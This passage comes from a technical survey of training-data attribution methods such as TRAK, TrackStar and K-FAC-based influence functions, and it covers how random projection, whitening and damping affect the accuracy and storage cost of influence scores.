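The gradients and probabilities all come from the $m$-th model. An optional last step shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the smallest ones to zero, since a prediction often depends on only a few training examples. Park and colleagues found this useful for image classification with ten or more classes, but not for their two-class tasks.

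Averaging over $M$ models smooths out differences caused only by the random training seed. Using a new projection matrix for each model also helps, because the projection errors partly cancel. However, averaging multiplies the training compute and the size of the store by $M$. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five training runs, so most of the benefit did not require 100 full training runs.

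The formula has no damping, so it works only when there are more training examples than projection dimensions. Otherwise, the matrix has no inverse. The GraSS experiments added damping.

### TRAK on language models

The original tests on language used small models and fine-tuning. Park and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text model from 2018, on 50,000 examples of the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question. With $k = 4{,}000$, TRAK gave a better trade-off between LDS and computing time than the other methods they tried. Across this task and three image tasks, TRAK performed nearly as well as datamodels, which fit attribution scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

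*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* also tests fact tracing on mT5-small, a multilingual model with 300 million parameters. The benchmark fine-tunes the model on Wikipedia abstracts. For each fact the model newly learns, an attribution method should rank the abstracts that state the fact at the top. Methods are scored by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct abstract. TRAK, with ten models and $k = 4{,}000$, scored 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn. BM25, a standard search formula that counts matching words and uses no model, scored 0.77.

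Retraining gave a very different result. Park and colleagues took 50 facts that the model had learned and fine-tuned it again with different sets of abstracts removed. Removing the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's top results and only 12% for the abstracts that state the facts. The model must have been able to learn many of the facts from other texts, for instance by combining two statements or by copying a pattern such as "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian". The benchmark therefore tests for texts that state a fact, which are not necessarily the texts that taught it to the model.

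TRAK's result did not hold in a larger search. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) repeated the fact-tracing test with its own implementation of TRAK. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 distracting sentences per query, as in the earlier tests, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences.

Chang and colleagues trace much of this failure to the weight $1-q$. TRAK computes one weight for a whole text from the average probability of its tokens. Apart from the sign, the gradient of a token's log-odds is its loss gradient divided by $1-q$, so a token predicted with probability 0.99 has a log-odds gradient 100 times as long as its loss gradient. A text contains many such tokens, and a single average weight cannot correct each one by the right amount. Applying the weight to each token separately raised the score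 from 0.001 to 0.122. Using loss gradients from the start avoids the problem. The missing unit normalisation accounted for much of the remaining gap.

### TrackStar's formula

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar, which corrects gradients both before and after projecting them, for searches on this scale. Each loss gradient $g$ becomes

$$u = \hat{F}_{\text{mix}}^{-1/2}\; P\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{u_{\text{query}}^{\top}\,u_{\text{train}}}{|u_{\text{query}}|\,|u_{\text{train}}|}.$$

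The vector $v$ holds an estimate of each parameter's mean squared gradient, which common optimisers already compute during training. Some parameters of a language model have much larger gradients than others and would otherwise dominate the inner products. Dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{v}$, entry by entry, brings all parameters to a similar scale. This amounts to whitening with only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The division has to come before projection because each projected number mixes many parameters, making it impossible to rescale them individually.

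The division can make projection require more computation. Dividing the entries of a layer's gradient by arbitrary numbers destroys its outer-product structure, so a program has to form the full gradient before projecting it. Adafactor, the optimiser that Chang and colleagues used, could in principle avoid this. It keeps only row and column averages of the squared gradients for each weight matrix, so one could scale the errors and the activations separately and still project them before multiplying.

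After projection, TrackStar whitens the gradients again with a $k \times k$ matrix, which can also correct for correlations between coordinates. LoGra whitens with the training gradients alone. Chang and colleagues found that this still left the same irrelevant passages near the top for many queries, because those passages resembled the template of the questions, such as "is located in the following country:". They therefore mix in a matrix computed from the query gradients:

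$$\hat{F}_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\hat{F}_{\text{query}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{F}_{\text{train}}.$$

Features that the queries share produce large eigenvalues in $\hat{F}_{\text{query}}$, and the inverse square root shrinks the gradients in those directions. The resulting gradients reflect more of the particular fact in each query.

The query matrix would not work well alone. A small set of queries can leave it with zero eigenvalues, and therefore no inverse, and it greatly inflates directions that are rare among the queries. Suppose a template direction has an eigenvalue of 100 in the query matrix, a rare direction has 0.01, and both have 1 in the training matrix. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the mixture multiplies components along the template direction by about 0.1 and those along the rare direction by about 3. The query matrix alone would multiply components along the rare direction by 10.

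Chang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ so that the query matrix outweighs the training matrix in roughly the 1,000 strongest of 65,536 query directions. This gave $\alpha = 0.90$ for Wikipedia sentences and $\alpha = 0.99$ for C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's longer passages have larger gradients, so the query matrix needs more weight to have the same effect.

Unit normalisation comes last. Without it, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant texts.

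The 65,536 dimensions consist of 16 blocks. For their 8-billion-parameter model, Chang and colleagues group the 32 layers in fours, treat attention and feed-forward weights separately, and project each group to 64 dimensions a side. They also compute the curvature matrix one block at a time. This reduces the matrix from 4.3 billion entries to 268 million, and inverting it takes about 256 times less computation, but the method ignores correlations between blocks.

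Chang and colleagues tested the corrections by adding them one at a time. The table shows the MRR for 5,415 facts and the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. It also shows how much one more training step on a retrieved sentence raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact.

| Corrections | MRR | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.35% |
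| Unit normalisation | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Unit normalisation, training matrix | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Unit normalisation, second moments | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Unit normalisation, second moments, training matrix | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| Unit normalisation, second moments, mixed matrix (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Unit normalisation made the biggest difference. The second moments and the training matrix seem to have largely the same effect, since using both was barely better than using the training matrix alone. This result only weakly supports the argument that outlying parameters need correcting before projection. Sindlinger and colleagues leave the second moments out of their version of TrackStar, and they probably lost little by doing so, judging by these figures. The mixed matrix mainly helped to find sentences that state the fact, raising the MRR by 0.07 but hardly changing the effect of the retrieved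 sentences on the model.

The mixed matrix also makes the scores specific to one set of queries. A new task requires whitening and normalising the stored gradients again, but not recomputing them. When no task is known in advance, Chang and colleagues use the training matrix alone.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first open-source implementation of TrackStar, released in a library that also includes K-FAC and EK-FAC. In the paper's test on GPT-2, TrackStar had a lower LDS than uncompressed EK-FAC. The two methods differ in both curvature and compression, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

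### Whitening with K-FAC before projecting

K-FAC makes it possible to whiten a gradient in the full parameter space without forming $F$. Call its two matrices for a layer $A$ (activations) and $S$ (errors). The inverse square root of the layer's curvature also splits into two, so the whitened gradient is $S^{-1/2}\,G\,A^{-1/2}$. Projecting it from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{out}}\,S^{-1/2}\,G\,A^{-1/2}\,P_{\text{in}}^{\top}.$$

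Sindlinger and colleagues describe two ways to compute this. The sketched scheme computes the full whitened gradient, then projects it. The fused scheme multiplies $P_{\text{out}}$ by $S^{-1/2}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ by $A^{-1/2}$ once, then applies the two products to every gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, whitening one full gradient takes about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications. The fused matrices are as small as those of an ordinary two-sided projection, so applying them directly to the errors and activations of a 512-token text takes about 500 times fewer multiplications.

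With the same projection matrices and damping, both schemes would give identical results because matrix multiplication is associative. But the fused scheme cannot use EK-FAC or the other scheme's damping, because it can scale the gradient only by one factor per activation direction and one per error direction.

For example, a layer might have two activation directions, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, and two error directions, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. K-FAC multiplies these eigenvalues to get curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1 for the four pairings. EK-FAC measures each pairing separately and might find 36, 9, 4 and 3. Multiplying one factor per direction can't produce those four numbers, because the first three force the last to be 1. The sketched scheme has access to the whole whitened gradient, so it can divide the component for each pairing by that pairing's own curvature.

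Ordinary damping causes the same difficulty. Adding 1 to each of the K-FAC values gives 37, 10, 5 and 2, which also cannot be split into one factor for each activation direction and one for each error direction. The fused scheme therefore damps the activation and error eigenvalues separately, adding a multiple of each side's average to that side's eigenvalues.

This can change the weights considerably. Suppose both averages are 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. A pairing with eigenvalues 10 and 0.01 has a damped curvature of 0.2 under the sketched scheme's joint damping and 1.11 under the fused scheme's separate damping, so its weight in the score is more than 80% lower in the fused scheme. If both eigenvalues are 0.01, the fused scheme gives the pairing about eight times as much weight as the sketched one.

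Whitening gradients before projecting them lets a gradient store keep more numbers per layer without also needing a huge $k \times k$ matrix, because the K-FAC matrices have the same size whatever the projection dimension. But estimating those matrices takes a separate pass over the training data before building the store, and EK-FAC takes another pass to correct the eigenvalues. The damping $\lambda$ is also built into the whitened gradients, so changing it generally means computing every gradient again. With TRAK or LoGra, one can try another $\lambda$ on the stored gradients.

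### How closely the K-FAC schemes agree

Sindlinger and colleagues compared these schemes on a GPT-2-type model they had trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They also included query batching, Grosse and colleagues' recomputation method, with rank-32 query gradients. Each query was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They scored every training sentence by the difference between its influence on the two.

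The rankings from the sketched and fused schemes had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 across four grammatical phenomena. Within the same scheme, the correlations between K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings were 0.97 or above. Rankings from query batching matched those from the projected schemes much less closely, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.75. The ordinary correlations between the scores were higher, at 0.55 to 0.85, which suggests that the methods agree more on the largest scores than on the rest of the ranking.

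These figures come from only 16 query pairs per phenomenon, although each pair had 500,000 candidate sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues treat the figures as a rough guide to how the schemes relate, not as a ranking.

The high agreement between the sketched and fused schemes shows that separate damping did little harm in this test. It does not show that either scheme is faithful to uncompressed influence, because both project the gradients. Query batching, the only scheme that keeps the training gradients whole, disagrees with both. Either projection noise or the rank-32 approximation could explain the disagreement. Grosse and colleagues found the approximation's error negligible for single queries, but the score here is a difference between two nearly identical sentences, so a small error in each can matter more. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with full query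 and training gradients.

Sindlinger and colleagues also measured retrieval quality on a larger set of query pairs, as the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the phenomenon in question. The table averages this share over the four phenomena.

| Scheme | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, sketched | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| K-FAC, sketched | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| K-FAC, fused | 52.7% | 54.1% |

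The fused scheme was about two percentage points behind sketched K-FAC on average. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it trailed by at most four points, on reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and was slightly ahead on words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. EK-FAC's correction added less than half a point, which Sindlinger and colleagues judged too little to justify another pass over the data. They used the fused scheme for their main experiments, where K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. Query batching took too much computation to run on the larger set. On the 16 pairs per phenomenon, it was never the most precise scheme but was always within six points of the best, so precision at the top of the list was fairly similar even though the rank correlation was low.

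## The distortion that matrix inversion adds

Suppose a model has two parameters and the curvature matrix $F = \text{diag}(1, 0.01)$, with no damping. A gradient of length 1 along the first parameter has a self-influence (its influence on itself) of 1/1 = 1, and a gradient of length 1 along the second has a self-influence of 1/0.01 = 100. Projecting with the single row (1, 1) turns both gradients into the number 1 and the curvature matrix into $PFP^{\top} = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01$. Both self-influences are then 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The second is about a hundred times too small, even though the projection preserves the length of both gradients.

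Averaging over random signs does not help, because the row (1, −1) gives the same two scores. The projection adds the two curvatures before the inversion, and their sum, 1.01, comes almost entirely from the steep direction's 1. The inverse therefore scales both directions as if they were steep.

In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu and colleagues work out how large $k$ must be to limit this error, which the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma does not cover. The required $k$ depends on the damping, the eigenvalues of $F$, and whether the query's gradient lies in the span of the training gradients.

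### Without damping, k must reach the rank

The rank $r$ of $F$ is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature, and those directions span the range of $F$. When $F$ is an average of outer products of training gradients, every training gradient lies in the range. The undamped score uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero.

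Hu and colleagues prove that projection preserves the undamped score exactly, for every pair of gradients in the range, if and only if $P$ never maps two different vectors in the range to the same result. This requires $k \geq r$, and a Gaussian matrix of that size meets the condition with probability 1. The projected scores then contain no noise at all, because an influence score does not depend on the choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $M$,

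$$(Mg_{\text{query}})^{\top}(MFM^{\top})^{-1}(Mg_{\text{train}}) = g_{\text{query}}^{\top}F^{-1}g_{\text{train}}.$$

When $P$ has at least $r$ rows, it only changes the coordinates used for the range. In the two-parameter example, adding (1, −1) as a second row recovers the scores of 1 and 100 exactly.

If $P$ has fewer than $r$ rows, it must send some nonzero direction in the range to zero. For example, the row (1, 1) sends the gradient (1, −1) to zero, so the projected score is 0, although the true self-influence is 1 + 100 = 101. So when $k < r$, no useful bound on relative error holds for all gradients in the range, whether the $k \times p$ matrix $P$ is random or learned from data.

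The rank is at most the number of training examples $n$, because the matrix is an average of $n$ outer products, and it usually reaches $n$ when the model has many more parameters than examples. Exact preservation for a million examples would then require a million numbers per gradient, or 2 TB in total at half precision, and a curvature matrix with a trillion entries. TRAK, which has no damping, used $k = 4{,}000$ for 50,000 examples in its BERT test, far below this threshold.

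### With damping, k must reach the effective dimension

With damping, the requirement is the effective dimension $d_\lambda$ instead of the rank, where $d_\lambda$ is the sum of $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ over all directions and $\mu$ is each direction's eigenvalue. The table gives $d_\lambda$ for a matrix with five eigenvalues at three levels of damping.

| Eigenvalue | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
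|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Effective dimension** | **4.4** | **2.5** | **0.6** |

The rank is 5 in every column. In a large model, the gap between the rank and the effective dimension can be much wider, depending on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the $j$-th eigenvalue is $1/j^2$ and the damping $\lambda$ is 0.0001, a million training examples give a rank of a million and an effective dimension of about 157. If the $j$-th eigenvalue is $1/j$, the effective dimension is about 46,000 with the same damping.

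Hu and colleagues prove that a projection dimension of order

$$k \approx \frac{d_\lambda + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

keeps the error below $\varepsilon$, on a scale described below, for all pairs of gradients in the range at once. Here $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky draw of $P$. The theorem covers Gaussian matrices and random signs, and Hu and colleagues also apply it to sparse transforms.

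The proof writes each gradient as $g = F^{1/2}y$, so the exact damped score becomes $y_{\text{query}}^{\top}F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}y_{\text{train}}$. The projected score has the same form, with $F$ replaced by $G = F^{1/2}P^{\top}PF^{1/2}$, a noisy version of $F$ that equals $F$ on average. The proof must then bound how far $G(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ can be from $F(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$.

The next step measures the noise after whitening. Whitening multiplies a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $\sqrt{\mu/(\mu+\lambda)}$, so the squares of these factors add up to the effective dimension. A standard result on random matrices says that the noise depends on this sum, however many directions contribute to it. With $k$ of the size above, it follows that

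$$\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(F+\lambda I) \preceq G+\lambda I \preceq \left(1+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(F+\lambda I),$$

where $\preceq$ means that the curvature on the left is no greater than that on the right in any direction. Inverting these matrices gives a difference of at most $\varepsilon/\lambda$. Because $F(F+\lambda I)^{-1} = I - \lambda(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the matrices in the two scores differ by $\lambda$ times that, or at most $\varepsilon$.

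A smaller $k$ is enough because the proof compares $F + \lambda I$ with $G + \lambda I$ instead of $F$ with $G$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1 and projection doubles the curvature of a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, the damped value rises only from 1.01 to 1.02. The more common proof technique requires $P$ to preserve every direction in the range to within a fraction $\varepsilon$, including these nearly flat ones, so it needs $k$ of order $r/\varepsilon^2$.

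Some matrices need a $k$ of order $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$. Hu and colleagues construct one with a large block of eigenvalues equal to $\lambda$. At these eigenvalues, the fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ is 1/2 and is most sensitive to a percentage error in $\mu$. If $k$ is smaller than the theorem requires, a Gaussian projection has at least a 1 in 32 chance of leaving some gradient with an error of order $\varepsilon$. The proof chooses that gradient after drawing $P$, in the direction where that draw gives the largest error.

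### The yardstick for the error

The theorem does not promise an error of at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the score. Its bound is

$$|\text{projected} - \text{exact}| \leq \varepsilon\sqrt{g_{\text{query}}^{\top}F^{+}g_{\text{query}}}\,\sqrt{g_{\text{train}}^{\top}F^{+}g_{\text{train}}},$$

where $F^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. The yardstick is thus made of undamped self-influences, although the score itself is damped. Undamped self-influence can be enormous for a gradient that points in a nearly flat direction, and the bound then permits a large error.

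The opening example shows the effect once $\lambda$ is set to 1.

| Pair of gradients | Exact score | Projected score | Error relative to the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| First with itself | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.25% |
| Second with itself | 0.990 | 0.498 | 0.5% |
| First with second | 0 | 0.498 | 5% |

Damping has removed most of the hundredfold error, but the second gradient's score is still half what it should be. This counts as an error of half a percent because the error is measured relative to the gradient's undamped self-influence, which is 100.

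The same gap appears in realistic settings. If $F$ is the average of outer products of $n$ linearly independent gradients, every training example has an undamped self-influence of exactly $n$, while the damped self-influences average $d_\lambda$. With 5,000 examples and an effective dimension of 100, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows an error of 500 in a score, although even self-influences average only 100. Reducing the allowed error to 10 would take $\varepsilon = 0.002$, for which the formula would require a $k$ of about 25 million before any constant factor. The theorem shows how $k$ should grow as damping weakens, but it is too loose to certify individual scores at the projection sizes people use.

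### Two-sided projection and K-FAC curvature

For K-FAC, which builds a layer's curvature from an activation matrix $A$ and an error matrix $S$, Hu and colleagues prove similar results for two-sided projection. Without damping, exact preservation requires a dimension of at least the rank of $A$ on the activation side and at least the rank of $S$ on the error side, so extra dimensions on one side cannot make up for too few on the other.

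With damping, the number of dimensions each side needs is on the order of its effective dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The damping for $A$ is $\lambda$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $S$, and the damping for $S$ is $\lambda$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of $A$. The total $k$ stored for a layer is the product of the two sides' dimensions, so it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much storage, compared with four times for a dense projection.

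Suppose both sides have an effective dimension of 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Leaving out constant factors, each side needs 1,000 dimensions, so the layer needs a million numbers. A dense projection would need about 10,000 numbers if the whole layer had an effective dimension of 100.

Hu and colleagues argue that this penalty comes from the method and not from a loose proof, because the activation side and the error side must each be accurate on their own. They prove a lower bound only for dense Gaussian projection. However, the noise calculation for gradients with a shared factor gives the same rate without a curvature matrix, since the variance there falls only as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

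The theorem assumes that the curvature matrix is a K-FAC product, which is true in Traceprop but need not be in LoGra. Hu and colleagues leave EK-FAC to future work because its corrected eigenvalues break the product structure the proof relies on.

### Leakage from query gradients

The guarantees so far require both gradients to lie in the range of $F$. Training gradients do when $F$ is their average outer product, but the gradient of a new query can have a component outside that range, orthogonal to every training gradient. This component contributes nothing to the exact score, but projection mixes it with the directions inside the range. Hu and colleagues call the resulting error leakage.

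For example, let $F = \text{diag}(1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, with training gradient (1, 0) and query gradient (0, 1). The exact score is 0. Projecting with the one-row matrix (1, 1) maps both gradients to 1 and the damped curvature to 2, so the projected score is 0.5, the same as the training example's influence on itself.

To limit leakage for $q$ queries, Hu and colleagues need a $k$ of order $(r + \log(q/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The rank is back in the requirement, even with damping. The error is then at most

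$$\varepsilon\,|g_{\text{train}}|\,|g_{\perp}|\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}+\frac{2\mu_{\max}}{\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $g_{\perp}$ is the part of the query gradient outside the range and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$. With $\mu_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the bracket equals 20,100, so the bound is weak exactly when damping is light.

Typical leakage is probably much smaller than this. For a Gaussian $P$, the projection of $g_{\perp}$ is independent of the projected training gradients and the projected curvature, because it comes from perpendicular directions. Leakage is therefore mean-zero noise with a standard deviation of at most about $|g_{\text{train}}|\,|g_{\perp}|/(\lambda\sqrt{k})$, which does not depend on the rank. This estimate applies when the query is fixed before $P is drawn, as is usual in attribution. Hu and colleagues do not prove a lower bound showing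 that controlling leakage requires a $k$ as large as the rank.

Leakage could still matter for language models, since a model with billions of parameters has many directions that a sample of training gradients does not cover. A K-FAC matrix with no zero eigenvalues removes leakage in the strict sense, because its range includes every direction. But a query gradient with large components along nearly flat directions then has a very large undamped self-influence, and the error bound in the main theorem is correspondingly large.

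### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-2

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers. Two of them, a logistic regression and a fully connected network, were trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. The third, a ResNet9, was trained on CIFAR-2, a two-class set of small photographs. Each classifier had 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, so the rank of $F$ was at most 5,000. They repeated every measurement with five independent draws of a sparse random projection.

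*Advancing Generative AI via the Science of Data* (Hu, 2026), a dissertation that includes the same experiments, plots the eigenvalues of the three curvature matrices. They fall by roughly four to eight orders of magnitude from largest to smallest, so the effective dimension is far smaller than the rank at moderate damping.

The experiments then compared projected scores with exact ones, scaling each error as the theorem does. Once $k$ was about as large as the effective dimension, the error began to fall at roughly the predicted rate, halving each time $k$ quadrupled. Since the queries were held-out test examples, these errors include leakage, which also seemed to shrink quickly as $k$ grew. The plots show the 95th percentile of the error, so they give little information about the worst pairs, which the theorem is about.

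Heavy damping (large $\lambda$) gave the smallest projection error because it makes the inverse insensitive to the details of $F$. But the best LDS usually came at an intermediate $\lambda$, where the curvature still affected the scores. Choosing $\lambda$ only to minimize projection error would therefore make it too large.

Hu and colleagues suggest choosing $\lambda$ first and then $k$. With $k$ fixed at a large value, one tries a range of $\lambda$ on a small validation set and keeps the value that gives the best LDS or other measure of usefulness. One then calculates the effective dimension at that $\lambda$ and sets $k$ to $C$ times this number. In their experiments, a $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough to come close to the best attainable LDS.

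With an effective dimension of 50, that range gives a $k$ between 500 and 5,000, and the upper end equals the rank in these experiments. The saving could be much greater with millions of training examples, if the effective dimension stays small.

None of the experiments used a language model, so the constant of 10 to 100 is untested on one. Measuring LDS is also harder at that scale because it requires retraining many models, and calculating the effective dimension is harder because it depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix too large to store. The eigenvalues of the projected matrix $\hat{F}$ give a rough check, but the effective dimension calculated from them can never exceed $k$ and is too low on average. If it is close to $k$, the projection is probably too small. Methods that invert a separate matrix for each layer need this check for every layer.

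### Useful scores below the rank

The rank barrier applies to guarantees that cover every gradient in the range, including any that $P$ happens to send to zero. Real gradients do not depend on the draw of $P$, so they are unlikely to point in exactly those directions. The barrier is therefore compatible with the results of TRAK, which predicts retrained models fairly well with a $k$ far below the number of training examples. LDS also adds up scores over large subsets of the training data, which makes it less sensitive to errors in individual scores.

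The exact undamped score may not be worth preserving. If the $n$ training gradients are linearly independent and $F$ is their average outer product, each example's undamped influence is $n$ on itself and 0 on every other training example. A projection that reproduced these scores exactly would therefore not help someone who used a training text as the query to find related examples.

A small projection also has part of the same effect as damping. In the opening example, if there is no damping and the row's two entries are drawn from a Gaussian distribution instead of being signs, the self-influences average 0.91 and 9.1 over draws, and the influence between the two gradients averages zero. Uncompressed gradients would give exactly these scores with $\lambda = 0.1$, which makes the effective dimension 1, equal to $k$. In larger problems, influence computed with an undamped Gaussian projection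 still approximately matches, on average, uncompressed influence with $\lambda$ chosen to make the effective dimension equal to $k$.

This would explain how TRAK can work without a damping term. It also suggests that increasing $k$ can make the scores worse, because a larger projection damps less.

### Tuning damping and projection dimension together

Park and colleagues noticed that TRAK's LDS sometimes fell as $k$ increased, but could not explain why. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trace the fall to poorly tuned damping. They varied the settings of several attribution methods on an MNIST network, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2, and GPT-2 with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated LDS from 50 retrained models in each experiment.

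TRAK did poorly with weak damping at a large projection dimension $k$, such as 8,192. When Wang, Deng and colleagues tuned the damping strength $\lambda$, the larger $k$ gave the better LDS. The scores of both TRAK and LoGra became more sensitive to $\lambda$ as $k$ grew. They suggest that a larger projected matrix is closer to having no inverse, which makes the scores less stable. This is consistent with the weaker implicit damping of a larger projection.

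Comparing projection sizes at a single fixed $\lambda$ can therefore be misleading. Accuracy may level off or fall only because the larger projection needed more damping. The GraSS experiments avoided this problem by tuning $\lambda$ in each case.

It is hard to know which $\lambda$ is best without retraining. Wang, Deng and colleagues observed that LDS usually rises to a single peak as $\lambda$ increases and then falls. They analyzed a smoother version of LDS, which uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, and derived an indicator for choosing $\lambda$ that needs no retrained models. The indicator worked well across several models and variants of influence functions. For models too large to retrain, such an indicator could replace the first step of Hu and colleagues' recipe.

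### Directions of low curvature

Hu and colleagues conclude that discarding low-curvature directions does not harm the approximation to the damped score. This follows from the theorem only if error is measured on the theorem's scale. In the opening example with $\lambda = 1$, discarding the second parameter would change its gradient's self-influence from 0.99 to 0, yet the error on that scale is 1%. The damped inverse multiplies gradient components along a flat direction by almost $1/\lambda$, its largest factor, so the direction's contribution is small only if the gradients themselves are small along it. Training gradients usually are, by the definition of $F$, but a query's gradient may not be.

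Evidence from retraining points the other way. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, report that components in low-curvature directions are "essential for high quality influence estimates". They work with uncompressed gradients and calculate $v = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}g_{\text{query}}$ by repeated correction:

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\left[(F+\lambda I)v - g_{\text{query}}\right].$$

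The step size $\alpha$ has to be smaller than 1 divided by the largest damped curvature, which makes progress in flat directions very slow. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the component along a direction with a damped curvature of 1 has nearly converged after 1,000 steps, while the component along a direction with a damped curvature of 0.01 has reached less than 10% of its final value. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping that mainly suppresses the flat directions.

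The ASTRA method multiplies each correction by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, which speeds up progress in those directions. With a starting point of zero, the same damping and a step size of 1, the first step gives the usual EK-FAC answer, and a few hundred more steps improve it. ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over models trained with different random seeds often raised this to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

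That improvement could come from better curvature estimates in every direction, so it does not by itself show that the flat directions matter. An ablation by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They used EK-FAC's eigenvectors to split $v$ into parts with different levels of curvature during the iterations and examined how each part affected the quality of the scores.

Hu and colleagues ask whether projection preserves the damped score at a given $\lambda$, while Wang, Nguyen and colleagues ask which directions help to predict retrained models. Their conclusions can both be right if the best $\lambda$ is small enough that the useful low-curvature directions still have curvature above it. Those directions then count towards the effective dimension, and the projection has to preserve them.

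But more damping can also help. Wang, Deng and colleagues tripled the LDS of an influence method by raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01. The method applies the inverse by conjugate gradients, another iterative procedure. Some flat directions may carry useful information and others mostly noise, and the boundary between them probably varies with the model and dataset.

Hu and colleagues leave open how projection and damping together affect the prediction of retrained models. The answer directly affects storage. With the five eigenvalues in the table above, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 raises the effective dimension from 2.5 to 4.4, close to the rank of 5. If eigenvalues fall as $1/j^2$, lowering $\lambda$ by a factor of 100 makes both the effective dimension and the gradient store that the recipe requires about ten times as large.

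## Learned directions, low-rank storage and quantisation compared with random projection

A random projection needs no fitting and works for any training set and any later query. But its noise depends only on $k$ and the lengths of the gradients, so the noise is no lower when most of that length lies in a few directions.

Suppose a query and a training example have unit-length gradients, each with 90% of its squared length in the same 1,000 directions and the rest spread evenly over 10,000 others. Storing only the 1,000 strong coordinates causes a typical error of about 0.001 in the inner product if the weak parts are unrelated. A random projection with $k = 1{,}000$ has a typical error of about 0.03 and would need about a million dimensions to match. But if a later query's gradient lies entirely in the weak directions, using only the strong coordinates gives every training example a score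 of zero, while the random projection is as accurate for that query as for any other.

Learned directions must also be stored, because they cannot be regenerated from a random seed. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 8,192 arbitrary directions would take up 131 TB. Practical methods therefore restrict which directions they can learn, or keep the random directions and save storage in other ways.

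### Arnoldi iteration

In an early method for large models, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues used Arnoldi iteration to find the directions in which the loss curves most (*Scaling Up Influence Functions*, 2022). Heo and colleagues describe this as approximating the dominant eigenvectors of the Hessian so that influence can be computed in a smaller space. The iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $F$ and removes any overlap with the earlier vectors, then repeats with the result. Software can compute each product without forming $F$. After enough steps, the vectors span a space that contains good approximations to the leading eigenvectors. Each gradient then needs only one coordinate per eigenvector, and inverting the curvature means dividing each coordinate's contribution by the corresponding eigenvalue.

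Each eigenvector has as many entries as the model has parameters, so 100 eigenvectors for an 8-billion-parameter model take 1.6 TB at half precision. This helps explain why the method ran out of memory in Choe and colleagues' tests.

### LoRIF

*LoRIF* (low-rank influence functions; Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random directions and compresses the projected gradients. It starts from LoGra's two-sided projection, which turns a layer's gradient into a small matrix. That matrix is a sum of one outer product per token, and these terms tend to be correlated, so a few outer products can approximate the whole sum. LoRIF finds $c$ such outer products by power iteration and stores their vectors instead of the matrix.

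For example, GPT-2 has feed-forward layers with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Projecting each side of such a layer's gradient to a quarter of its size gives a 192 × 768 matrix with 147,456 entries. With $c = 1$, LoRIF stores 192 + 768 = 960 numbers.

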